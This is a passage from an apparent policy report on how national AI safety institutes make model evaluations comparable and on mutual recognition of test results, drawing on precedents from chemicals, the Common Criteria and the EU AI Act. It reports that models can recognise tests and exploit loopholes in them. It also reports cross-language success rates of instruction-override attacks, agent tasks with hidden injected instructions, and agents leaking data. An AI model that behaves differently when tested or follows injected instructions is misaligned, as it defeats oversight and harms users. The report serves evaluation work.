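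NIST is also pursuing both approaches to comparability, fixing the test and adapting it. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (NIST, 2026) describes a new testing programme that will run volunteers' models on hidden data with common metrics and scoring. This fixes almost the whole scenario and makes it harder for developers to train their models on the questions. In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments on another draft, AI 200-2, which favours methods tailored to each application. A hospital may learn more about its own software from a tailored test, but the results will be harder to compare with another hospital's, especially one in another country.

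Neither of the Network's two documents cites an OECD or UNESCO text, and none appears among the 27 entries in the July bibliography. NIST's announcement of AI 800-2 doesn't mention either organisation, though the draft cites NIST's risk management framework, which borrowed from the OECD. The Network's advice on languages and cultures resembles UNESCO's concern about who will use a system and in which language, but there is no sign that the Network took the idea from UNESCO. The OECD may have influenced some of the vocabulary, but the methods for making results comparable came from elsewhere.

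### Test results and real use

Two comparable results can both be wrong about how a system behaves in use. Suppose two institutes test a chatbot with conversations in which a teenager describes suicidal thoughts clearly and in complete sentences. Both might find that the chatbot fails only 1% of the time. Real teenagers may use slang, make jokes or mention their plans midway through a conversation about homework, and the chatbot could fail them much more often. The institutes' agreement would then make the 1% figure look more trustworthy than it was.

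*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that reliable safety testing before release had become harder. More than 100 experts contributed, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, including the OECD. The report says that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed before release. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators report whenever a model says it is being tested, but warns that a model may notice without saying so. Using the same test in every country could make dangerous capabilities even easier to miss. If the questions become widely known, developers can train their models on them, and all the institutes would then get the same misleading results.

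Higher scores may not bring more dependable behaviour either. The Princeton researchers studied 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. They measured reliability by whether agents behaved consistently, coped with changes such as a reworded request, and could tell when they were likely to fail. The researchers consider the findings preliminary, and newer models may do better. An institute that measured only accuracy could still have missed how little reliability improved.

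Institutes can check a test by treating its result as a forecast. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes simulating the situations a model will encounter in use, so that a developer can predict the rate of bad behaviour before release and later compare it with the rate users encounter. For example, the chatbot's maker might predict one dangerous reply in every 1,000 conversations about suicide. If reviewers later found five in every 1,000, the institutes would know that the simulation had missed something, even if their own results had agreed closely.

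This is harder for agents that use tools. To test the bank agent realistically, an evaluator would have to recreate accounts, payments and customer records that change as the agent works. Checking the forecast also requires data from real use, which companies usually hold and which may contain very private conversations. An institute would need the company's cooperation or a legal right to the data.

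## What joint tests by national institutes have found

National institutes have measured some of these differences in joint tests. The International Network held three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and Korea and Singapore later ran another test on their own.

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Systems | Test material | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Britain, Singapore and the United States | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | Comparison with an answer key |
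| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore, with repeat runs by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | One judge model, and human raters |
| Agents (fraud and leaks), July 2025 | Singapore, with variations by France and Korea | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Two judge models, and human raters |
| Agents (cybersecurity), July 2025 | Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia | Two unnamed open models | 119 puzzles | Whether the agent found a hidden piece of text |
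| Korea and Singapore, January 2026 | Both institutes, separately | Three agents | 12 everyday tasks | Yes-or-no criteria for each task |

*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the main focus of the July 2025 exercise as "improving testing methods, not ranking models". The models tested are now out of date, so their scores no longer help anyone choose one. The lasting findings are about how much a score depended on who ran the test, which language they used and who judged the answers.

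### One model, three institutes

In the pilot, staff from the British, Singaporean and American institutes met weekly in October and November 2024 to test the same model. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the American institute measured 96.4% accuracy, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The results differed even though the problems have definite answers and all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes, whose results differed most, used the same examples.

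The institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the gap came from differences in how each team's software picked out the final answer and how long it allowed answers to be. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2%.

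The institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions on another benchmark, SQuAD2.0, which tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage and recognise when the passage doesn't contain the answer.

| Institute | How it prompted the model | Score (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
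| United States | Detailed instructions tuned to this benchmark, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The British score is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score to the most the model could do. A reader who saw only the final scores from both benchmarks couldn't have known that the other gap came from a software problem and this one from a reasonable choice. The institutes could tell because they had shared their code, transcripts and prompts. A company or government might be reluctant to share these if a certificate depended on the result.

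In a similar check during the February 2025 exercise, Japan and Australia repeated Singapore's tests in Japanese and Mandarin with the same settings but slightly different computing arrangements. The published report includes some of their results but doesn't compare them side by side with Singapore's, so it provides little evidence of how much the computing arrangements mattered.

Some joint tests don't use shared scenarios. When the American and British institutes examined OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, they ran what NIST called "separate but complementary tests". Separate tests cover more risks in the short time before a release, but neither institute's result can confirm the other's.

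### Settings and faults in the cybersecurity tests

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how three members of the Network tested agents on cybersecurity puzzles, in which an agent must solve a security problem to find hidden text. The teams used two public collections, one of 40 difficult puzzles and one of 79 easier ones. They agreed on a common set-up of ten attempts per puzzle and at most 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. Each team then changed a few settings to see the effect.

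Most of the changes mattered less than the teams had expected. Rewording the instructions had no significant effect, and neither did removing one of the agent's tools, because the agents usually found another way to do the same task. Doubling the token budget produced almost no additional successes. The choice of puzzles mattered far more, as the agents given the standard instructions solved roughly 57% to 68% of the easier collection and about 8% to 11% of the harder one.

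This result differs from the pilot's, where small details moved the scores by several points, but both suggest that testers can't reliably guess which details matter. Seah and colleagues recommend trying different settings on a few representative tasks before the full test.

The results section shows that Model E performed worse at higher temperatures, which make answers more random, while Model F hardly changed. The summary of key findings swaps the two labels, as does UK AISI's shorter account, *International joint testing exercise*. The mistake is harmless in a research report about unnamed models, but a certifier who used the summary to choose test settings would choose the wrong ones for both agents.

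The teams also found faults in the puzzles. One set of instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another puzzle, the agents apparently couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser, and all 20 attempts failed. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. More capable agents might have worked around these problems, but the scores probably understated what the two models could do. Three institutes could also agree on a result simply because they had all used the same faulty puzzle.

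Repeated attempts were useful because the models' results varied. Of the 79 easier puzzles, Model E solved 39 on some attempts but not others, and Model F solved 45 inconsistently. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The language tests, however, mostly used one run for each model and language, so small differences between languages may be partly due to luck.

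### Translating a scenario

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages for the February 2025 exercise. Some prompts were originally in Japanese. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions.

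People or translation software first translated the prompts, and native speakers checked the translations. Translators had to leave some things unchanged, including computer code, ciphers, numerals and people's names. This kept the prompts similar across languages but could also make them less natural. For example, an English name in the middle of a Farsi sentence mixes scripts that run in opposite directions, which is harder for both models and human checkers to handle.

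Small changes in wording could change the test. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and sounds much more innocent. A model that helped with the Malay request had not necessarily failed the English test. In another prompt, the translators changed "Hello" to "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish only because "Helo" isn't an English word.

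Even a well-translated prompt can be a poor test in some countries because laws differ. One prompt involved copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* without permission. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Copyright in Eliot's work had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the request was harmless there. Raters in a country with longer copyright protection could reasonably fail the same answer.

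Translating the agent tasks was harder because the agents also used simulated tools, such as programs for searching messages or sending money. The institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools into eight languages. They kept the names of tools and variables in English where local programmers would normally do so, but tried to translate names and other details that appeared in both a task and a tool.

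Kenya had written fraud tasks involving the phone company Safaricom and its payment service M-Pesa. To adapt the tasks for its Hindi version, Singapore replaced these with Airtel and Airtel Money, which are more familiar in India. It also replaced some references to IBANs, a type of international bank account number, with UPI, an Indian payment system. These weren't exact equivalents, but they made the tasks more believable.

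Translation sometimes made a task harder without changing its meaning. For the Telugu version, translators wrote people's names in Telugu script in both the task and the tool. Some agents converted a name back into the Latin alphabet before searching for it, so the tool found no match and the task failed. Seah and colleagues therefore recommend human review of every translation and warn that find-and-replace isn't enough.

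### How safe the models were in other languages

In the February 2025 exercise, human raters judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Both models were usually slightly safer in English, but results in every other language were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English results. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the differences to the content of the answers and the rest to differences between raters.

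The gap between languages was widest for attempts to override a model's instructions. Japan's institute found that these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other model 33% and 23% of the time. In Korea's comparison, 98 attacks worked only in Korean and 29 only in English.

The models were not always safer in English, and both handled privacy questions worse in English than in several other languages. Their average results in French and English differed by only about one percentage point, but the differences on individual tests were larger. The models did better in French on one set of privacy questions and better in English at resisting attacks.

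Some languages also had an easier test. Canada's Cantonese and Farsi versions left out the attacks, which were the hardest part for most languages, so their overall results can't be compared directly with those for Japanese or Korean.

The models often replied in the wrong language. In one set of Japanese tests, 62% of the answers were in English, and one model answered more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts in English. Raters marked some incomprehensible Telugu answers as harmless because such answers couldn't help anyone commit a crime. Those answers may have raised the model's safety score, but they would not help a Telugu speaker with a legitimate question.

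The agent exercise produced larger differences. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent passed in seven of the nine languages.

| Language | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% |
| Telugu | about 33% | about 14% |

France's and Korea's chapters give Agent A's English score as about 60% instead of 57%, perhaps because they treated unclear cases differently. With only 156 tasks, the margin of error on Agent A's scores is about plus or minus eight points. The difference between English and Hindi could be partly chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the larger difference between English and Telugu.

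The pass rate is hard to interpret because it combines three kinds of task. In 93 tasks, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused. In 38, the user made an innocent request, but a tool returned hidden instructions that the agent had to ignore. The other 25 were innocent but risky, such as sending a message to one of two people with the same name, and the agent had to finish the task safely or ask for clarification. An agent that refused every request would do nothing useful, but it would pass the first 93 tasks and score 60%, slightly above the best result in the table.

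France's institute therefore recommends reporting each kind of task separately, and Korea's wants a separate refusal rate. Separate reporting also helps when comparing languages, because an agent that can't use its tools may look safer on one kind of task and worse on another. Agent B resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but Canada's institute suspected that it was just less able to follow them. If so, the agent could become more dangerous in Farsi as its Farsi improves.

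Korea also compared results task by task, which is more informative than comparing two averages. Of 239 pairs, the agents passed 62 in both languages and failed 118 in both. They passed 50 only in English and 9 only in Korean. Chance would be very unlikely to produce a split this uneven. But the Korean and English ratings didn't all come from the same people, so stricter Korean raters could account for some of the difference.

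### Automated judges and human raters

People rated the answers in every language, so the exercises also tested the judge models. The table shows how often a judge disagreed with the human raters. For the agents, the table uses the judge that generally agreed with the human raters more often.

| Language | Chat answers, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5% or less | 12% on fraud, 20% on leaks |
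| French | 8.3% | 10% on fraud, 20% on leaks |
| Korean | 6.7% | 9% on fraud, 25% on leaks |
| Farsi | 8.9% | 22% overall |
| Hindi | Not tested | 27% on fraud, 25% on leaks |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | 30% on fraud, 45% on leaks |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | 34% on fraud, 52% on leaks |
| Telugu | 15.0% | 35% to 40% overall |
| Japanese | 18.9% | No overall figure |

Cantonese and Malay, which were included only in the February exercise, were also at 5% or less. Across all languages in the agent exercise, UK AISI reports average disagreement rates of about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other.

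The figures for different languages are not fully comparable. Seah and colleagues put the overall range for the better judge at 15% to 36%, which doesn't fit the 34% and 52% in Australia's chapter on Mandarin. This may be because some chapters compared the exact type of failure as well as whether the agent passed. France's chapter on the chat exercise reports only 3% disagreement about whether answers were acceptable, so the 8.3% in the table may partly reflect disagreement about what counts as a refusal.

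In results published by Japan's institute, people considered 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable. The judge caught 41 of these, missed 40 and flagged no acceptable answers. Its ratings therefore gave a failure rate of about 10%, compared with 20% from people's ratings, a difference large enough to change a fail to a pass.

Judges were usually too lenient. Often a model warned that something was illegal and then explained how to do it, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. In the agent exercise, however, both judges were stricter than the human raters in Mandarin. Judges were also sometimes inconsistent between languages. One prompt asked for a ballad about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The judge accepted the English version, whose hero was called Caleb, but marked the Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan name, as endorsing illegal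 weapons.

The human ratings were imperfect too. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Several languages had only one rater. In the February exercise, raters could see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have made the two agree more often. Singapore moved those verdicts to a separate sheet for the agent exercise, so the higher disagreement in July may partly reflect more independent human ratings, although judging an agent's whole series of actions is also harder than judging one answer.

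Newer judge models may do better than those of 2025, but an institute would still need native speakers to check. Japan and Korea suggest breaking the judgement into smaller steps instead of asking only whether an answer is acceptable.

### Korea and Singapore's data leak test

Korea and Singapore took up that suggestion in their own test of agents. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* announced the test in January 2026, and a full paper followed in June. The Network's agent exercise had shown that agents could mishandle private information even when nobody was attacking them, so the two institutes tested only ordinary requests. Their 12 tasks included welcoming a new employee, booking a flight and handling refunds under a company's policy.

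The institutes agreed on the scenarios and the main features of the agents, but each built its own test environment to find out whether differences between environments affected the findings. Both used a language model to play the user, for example, but Korea's agent had to decide when to ask the user a question, while Singapore's software alternated between the agent and the user. An agent that rarely asks for help might therefore learn more from the user in Singapore's environment than in Korea's.

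This approach has an advantage over copying one environment. If an agent leaks the same information in both institutes' environments, the cause is unlikely to be a fault in one institute's software. If it leaks in only one, the institutes have to work out which difference between the environments mattered, as they did in the pilot.

Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, explain how the institutes made the scoring less subjective. Each task had five to 15 yes-or-no criteria, written as facts wherever possible. For instance, the judge had to decide whether any email contained an access key, rather than whether any contained "sensitive information". The judge checked what the agent had sent, since the agent's final message might not mention the leak.

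The institutes scored correctness and safety separately, so an agent could no longer get a good overall result by refusing everything. An agent that fails early can also get a misleadingly high safety score. For example, if a task has ten safety criteria and the agent breaks down after the first step, when only two apply, it scores 100% for meeting both, although the other eight were never tested. Baek and colleagues therefore also counted how often a criterion didn't apply.

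None of the three agents completed every scenario both correctly and safely. They often finished the task but looked up information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong people. A company that checked only whether the task was finished would have missed these failures. The testers also had some trouble with their methods, because some agents behaved as though they knew they were in a simulation and the model playing the user sometimes acted as the assistant.

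### Shared scenarios without a pass mark

These exercises are good evidence that institutes in different countries can share test scenarios. Nine Network members with different languages and legal systems agreed on tasks and instructions for raters, and produced results for hundreds of prompts. Working together also exposed mistakes that a single institute might have missed, such as Singapore's low score in the pilot.

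However, the countries did not share the work evenly. Singapore ran the main fraud and leak tests, wrote the instructions for raters and led the analysis. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks in English. Kenya wrote ten new tasks, rated the Kiswahili results, wrote the chapter about them and helped analyse the cybersecurity tests. But a country that only adapts other people's scenarios has little influence over which harms they cover. The OECD and UNESCO also seem to have had little influence over this, since neither appears in the reference lists for the chat exercise or the fraud and leak tests.

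None of the Network's three exercises led to a certificate or set an overall pass mark. Agents could pass or fail individual tasks, but the institutes never decided how many tasks an agent had to pass to be safe enough. In the language and agent exercises, they also did not disclose which model received which score. Buyers and regulators therefore couldn't have used the results to accept or reject a product.

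To set a pass mark, the institutes would have had to settle questions they left open. For example, raters disagreed about whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. More attempts or a better judge model would not resolve this, because the answer depends on what the patient agreed to and on each country's privacy law. Two countries could use the same task and agree on what the agent did, but disagree about whether it was good service or a leak.

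## When one country accepts another's test results

The institutes in these joint exercises shared their results, but no government had to rely on them. Under mutual recognition, a regulator has to accept a foreign test or certificate even if it would rather have run its own test. It might have to accept only the data, such as the number of dangerous answers, and draw its own conclusion, or it might have to accept a certificate, which already contains someone else's conclusion.

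Suppose a Swiss company makes a talking doll that runs on a language model, and a laboratory in Zurich finds that the doll gives a dangerous answer in 20 of 2,000 test conversations, or 1%. A French regulator could rely on this result if five conditions held.

| Condition | What France would need | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| A shared test method | Zurich used conversations and a scoring rule that France also accepts | The 1% might leave out answers that France considers dangerous |
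| Competent laboratories | An accreditation body has checked the laboratory's staff, methods and records | The laboratory might have missed half of the dangerous answers |
| Access to evidence | French officials can read the transcripts, or at least a sample | They could not investigate a surprising result |
| Agreement on what the result means in law | The rules say whether the report is one piece of evidence or full proof of compliance | France could accept the report and still demand a second test |
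| Trust that the other side will act on failures | Swiss authorities warn France and order a correction if the doll later harms a child | A dangerous doll could stay on sale in France |

Countries do not yet require the same tests or methods. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found tests of whether people can stop or override an AI system in only two of the 20 jurisdictions it covered, through India's guidelines and a framework from the Australian state of New South Wales. The OECD's principle on overriding AI systems has therefore spread further than tests of it. The survey also found that companies usually check their own systems and independent assessors tend to be involved only at certification. Much of the evidence that one country might accept from another would therefore come from the company selling the product.

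### Who checks the testers

An accreditation body decides whether a laboratory is competent, but a French regulator may know no more about a Swiss accreditation body than about the laboratory it assessed. Accreditation bodies therefore review one another and sign recognition arrangements. Two international networks, IAF for certifiers and ILAC for laboratories, built these arrangements before Global Accreditation Cooperation took over the work.

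Qiao and colleagues count membership of an IAF or ILAC arrangement as a sign that a country is ready for mutual recognition in AI. It is a weak sign, because an accreditation body may be very good at judging laboratories that test drinking water but have no staff who can judge a test that tries to make a doll say something dangerous. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that the networks provide the infrastructure for mutual recognition but still have to extend it to AI. It also proposes certifying a company's management procedures and its product jointly, which would reduce the risk that a foreign buyer takes good procedures as proof that the doll is safe.

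*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an accreditation programme for the people and firms that audit leading AI developers. All auditors would need basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialists could earn further endorsements. Governments could require the use of accredited audit firms when they buy AI. The paper also calls for a system that several jurisdictions regard as legitimate, so that no single government can capture it. Singapore's framework also proposes introducing accreditation eventually.

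An accreditation body could also test every laboratory that applies by sending each one the same model with, say, 40 known faults planted in it. If one laboratory finds 36 faults and another finds 15, a foreign regulator learns more from those results than from either laboratory's procedures manual.

### Chemicals: accepting the data

The OECD runs one of the best-established systems for accepting foreign test results, though it covers chemicals, not AI. Testing one new pesticide ingredient for its effects on health and the environment costs a company about €21.5 million, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. If every country required its own version of the tests, the company would have to repeat much of this work, and laboratories would use more animals.

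OECD countries began working together on chemical safety in 1971 by sharing information about particular substances, such as mercury. By the mid-1970s thousands of new products were reaching the market every year, and governments could not keep up by discussing a few at a time. They therefore agreed on the OECD Test Guidelines, which describe how to carry out a study, and the OECD Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which cover how a laboratory plans, records and reports one.

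Under the OECD Council's 1981 Decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD), if a laboratory in one member country follows both sets of rules, the other members must accept its data when they assess risks to health and the environment. A Decision is binding, unlike the Recommendation the Council later chose for AI.

A further act in 1989 requires each country to monitor its own laboratories and allows other countries to ask about a laboratory they have good reason to doubt. Inspectors from other OECD countries now visit each national monitoring programme every ten years. A company can tell the OECD if a country rejects a study that it should have accepted. In 1997 the Council set out how non-members could join the system, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have become full participants alongside the OECD's 38 members.

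Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system, each government still decides whether to allow a product. France could ban a pesticide and Australia could allow it after reading the same study, because countries keep the right to set their own level of protection. They only have to agree on how to measure toxicity. Governments that disagree about the acceptable failure rate for a talking doll could use the same arrangement.

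The OECD estimates that its chemical safety programme saves governments and industry about €318 million a year and costs about €8 million, for a net saving of roughly €309 million. It also estimates that the programme spares about 32,700 laboratory animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals. To produce these estimates, the OECD used company surveys and assumed that, without Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD), a second country would refuse 30% of the data on industrial chemicals and 35% of the data on new pesticides and biocides (products such as disinfectants).

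The largest item, €207 million for pesticides, is 35% of a €21.5 million test programme, multiplied by 27.5 avoided repeats a year. If the true share of refused data were 20% instead of 35%, that item would fall to about €118 million. The companies that answered the surveys benefit from the system, and the OECD was judging its own programme. But the estimate leaves out the value of selling products sooner, which industry sources think could be about as large as the savings on testing. The exact total is doubtful, but the programme costs so little that it would be worth having even at a fraction of the estimated benefit.

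### IT security: accepting certificates up to a limit

Information security has a system for recognising certificates between countries, based on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. Countries used to have their own standards and certification procedures, which made it expensive to sell a product worldwide, as Sweden's defence procurement agency, FMV, explains in *Common Criteria Recognition Agreement (CCRA)*. Several governments agreed first on the common standard and then on a framework for recognising one another's certificates.

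Evaluation Assurance Levels (EAL) 1 to 7 indicate how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, not how secure it is. At the lower levels, evaluators mostly study the product's documents and test it from the outside. Higher levels require much more evidence about its internal design.

The first version of the current arrangement dates from May 2000, and a revised version replaced it in September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's information security agency. Countries now recognise certificates up to EAL 2, or up to EAL 4 if the work follows a *collaborative protection profile*, a set of requirements that an international group of specialists has written for one type of product. Without such a profile, other countries treat a certificate at EAL 3 or above as if it were EAL 2 (Common Criteria's *Certified Products*).

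A German evaluator could therefore spend months examining a firewall's design, but a Japanese buyer would get recognition only for a much simpler check. The limit may exist because deeper evaluations depend more on the evaluator's judgement, which is hard to check from abroad. A shared profile replaces some of that judgement with agreed steps.

AI regulators could copy this approach by recognising the simplest tests first. France might accept Zurich's count of dangerous answers in 2,000 fixed conversations, but not its opinion after three weeks of trying to break the doll's safeguards. France could accept that kind of opinion later, if specialists from several countries agreed how to carry out such attacks.

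The Common Criteria has also brought together many of the governments that now test AI. *Who recognizes CC certificates?*, from CCUF, a forum of people who use the standard, lists 28 signatories. They include eight of the nine countries in the International Network, all except Kenya. China is not on the list either.

| | Chemicals | IT security | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What countries fixed first | Test methods and laboratory rules | A common standard for evaluation | Voluntary guidance on running automated tests |
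| What they must accept | Test data | Certificates, up to a set level | Nothing under a general AI agreement |
| What each country still decides | Whether to restrict the chemical | Whether to require or buy the product | Everything |
| How long it took | 10 years from the first joint work to the binding Decision, and 16 more to a procedure for non-members | 14 years from the first version of the arrangement to the current limits | The Network is two years old |

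UK AISI hopes that the Network's guidance will make evaluations more comparable. The guidance is closer to the OECD's laboratory rules than to its test guidelines, because it mostly covers how to document and justify a test. But no inspectors check whether evaluators follow it. AI testing is at roughly the stage the OECD's chemicals programme had reached in the 1970s.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

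A chemical does not change after a laboratory tests it, so a sound 1995 study of a solvent still describes that solvent. Lee and colleagues explain that the safety case for a traditional product largely stays settled until the next design change. An AI company, however, may update its model every few weeks. If the doll's maker does so every six weeks, and testing and official review take four months, the doll in the shops will be two or three versions newer than the one tested in Zurich by the time France accepts the report.

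The usual reply is to tie each result to a version. France would recognise the report on version 7 and ask for a short retest of version 8, with a full test only if the scores moved by more than an agreed amount. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of verified safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe), which regulators could use to trace changes between versions. Software is a better precedent here than chemicals, because the Common Criteria already deals with products that need updates and its arrangement recognises assessments of how a developer fixes flaws. Versioning still depends on the company to report changes honestly, because a regulator that reaches the model only through the internet cannot easily tell whether it has been replaced.

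Chemical regulators also broadly agree on what counts as harm, such as a tumour, even when they disagree about a safe dose. Rules on AI fairness and content vary much more, as China's standard for generative AI shows. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which compares AI with medicine and aviation, likewise concludes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard.

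Countries could avoid part of this problem by exchanging data instead of verdicts, as they do under MAD. For example, the test of the welfare tool described earlier produced figures for two definitions of fairness, so each country could apply the definition it preferred. For content rules, a regulator could rescore the foreign laboratory's transcripts under its own law. Lee and colleagues note that many AI evaluations have no stable right answer, which is another reason to share the transcripts as well as the score.

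A second country can rescore the first laboratory's results only if that laboratory collected the data the second country needs. If Swiss testers never recorded the applicants' sex, nobody could later calculate whether a hiring tool treated men and women equally. Rescoring thousands of transcripts also costs money, though less than repeating the conversations.

The hardest difference to resolve between chemical and AI testing is how much of a test can be published. The OECD puts its chemical test guidelines online for free, and this doesn't change how toxic a pesticide is. But developers can train AI models on published questions, so ISED recommends that evaluators hold back part of every test set. Holding back a few questions is not enough, because a developer can use the published ones to generate thousands of similar questions. The Canadian institute suggests that impartial outside bodies,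 including the Network's members, could keep the private questions and run the tests.

If several bodies kept separate sets of test questions, a leak from one would not spoil the others, but the sets might not be equally hard. Suppose Korea and France each write 1,000 private questions for talking dolls and try them on the same five models. On average, the models fail 4% of the Korean questions and 6% of the French ones. A regulator would know that a 6% failure rate in France roughly matches 4% in Korea. Examination boards make similar adjustments when one year's paper is harder than another's. The adjustment would be less reliable for a new model that was very different from the original five, so the bodies would have to repeat the comparison regularly.

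A private test can also leak while an evaluator is using it, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers may be able to see every question. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need to protect their tests just as developers need to protect their models, and that current methods protect the evaluators poorly. If the test ran on the evaluator's computers instead, the developer would have to hand over the model, and somebody could steal it.

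### Results that institutes cannot share

Some tests would be dangerous to publish even if nobody trained on them. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain correct instructions for making one, and a report on how testers defeated a model's safeguards could help a criminal do the same. ISED favours openness by default but recommends *selective disclosure*, with different details for three audiences.

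| Audience | What it could receive after a weapons test |
|---|---|
| The public | The purpose, the general method, the uncertainty and perhaps some harmless sample questions |
| Trusted bodies, such as governments and Network institutes | More sensitive details, under controls |
| The developer | The weaknesses it needs to fix |

For recognition, the important distinction is between what the public can see and what trusted bodies can see. A Network institute might see enough of a Canadian test to judge it. A regulator in Brazil, which participates fully in MAD but is not in the Network, might receive only the public version and would have to take the result on trust or ignore it. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (November 2026), governments promised a shared repository, which will also need rules on who may see what.

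Even allied governments withhold some information from each other. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argued that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. The two institutes are in an unusual position because leading AI companies operate in their countries. A company may give its home government access to an unreleased model but deny it to nine other governments, which then could not repeat the test even if they had the questions.

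National-security tests therefore fit the chemicals model badly. MAD requires governments to accept data, and a secret test provides little data to accept. An institute could still tell a partner that a model exceeded an agreed danger level, and the partner might act on the warning because it trusts the source. Governments already treat intelligence this way. But such a warning is a poor basis for a certificate, because a company refused certification could not examine the evidence against it. A government might also prefer to keep quiet about a failure by one of its own companies.

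For these tests, countries might recognise each other's testers instead of individual results. Officials with security clearance could visit the other country's institute, watch a test and check how the institute developed the questions. OECD inspectors do something similar when they review a national monitoring programme without repeating its laboratories' studies.

### Foreign assessors under the EU AI Act

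Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows an assessment body established outside the EU to do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU. A laboratory in Zurich, for example, could not qualify on competence alone. The body must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Recital 127 links this arrangement to the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade.

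The European Commission lists EU mutual recognition agreements with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States, but not with Britain, Korea or Singapore. The agreements cover named sectors, such as electrical products for Japan and machinery for New Zealand (OECD). None appears to cover the AI Act's requirements. Sekine (2024) noted in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* that the EU was not promoting AI governance in its trade or digital agreements either.

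These agreements do not generally require identical laws. A Japanese body can assess products against EU rules, and a European body can assess them against Japanese rules, so Japan would not need its own version of the AI Act. But each side normally gains something from such an agreement, and a country that does not require outside assessment of AI products has little to offer European exporters in return.

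Switzerland has the closest arrangement with the EU. The two sides treat many of their product rules as equivalent, so a Swiss body can assess a toy under Swiss law and the maker can sell it in the EU. But Switzerland's communications office, OFCOM, warned in its *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) that the agreement did not cover the AI Act. It counted 12 of the agreement's 20 product sectors, including toys and medical devices, where products with high-risk AI would need an additional assessment by a body in the EU. That count predates the EU's 2026 amendments, which delayed these duties and changed the rules for machinery.

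If the talking doll counted as high-risk, its maker would have to pay for the second assessment, appoint a representative in the EU to deal with the AI requirements and put the importer's address on the box. OFCOM concluded that to avoid this, Switzerland would have to adapt its product rules to the AI Act, and both sides would have to extend the agreement.

Matching rules may not be enough for one country to accept another's test results. Switzerland adopted medical device legislation corresponding to the EU's, but the EU has refused to update their mutual recognition agreement since May 2021 because of a wider dispute about how the two sides manage their relations. As a result, Swiss manufacturers lost recognition for their medical devices. Swiss authorities also lost access to the EU's joint monitoring of these devices, which makes it harder for them to react quickly to unsafe ones, according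 to the Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026).

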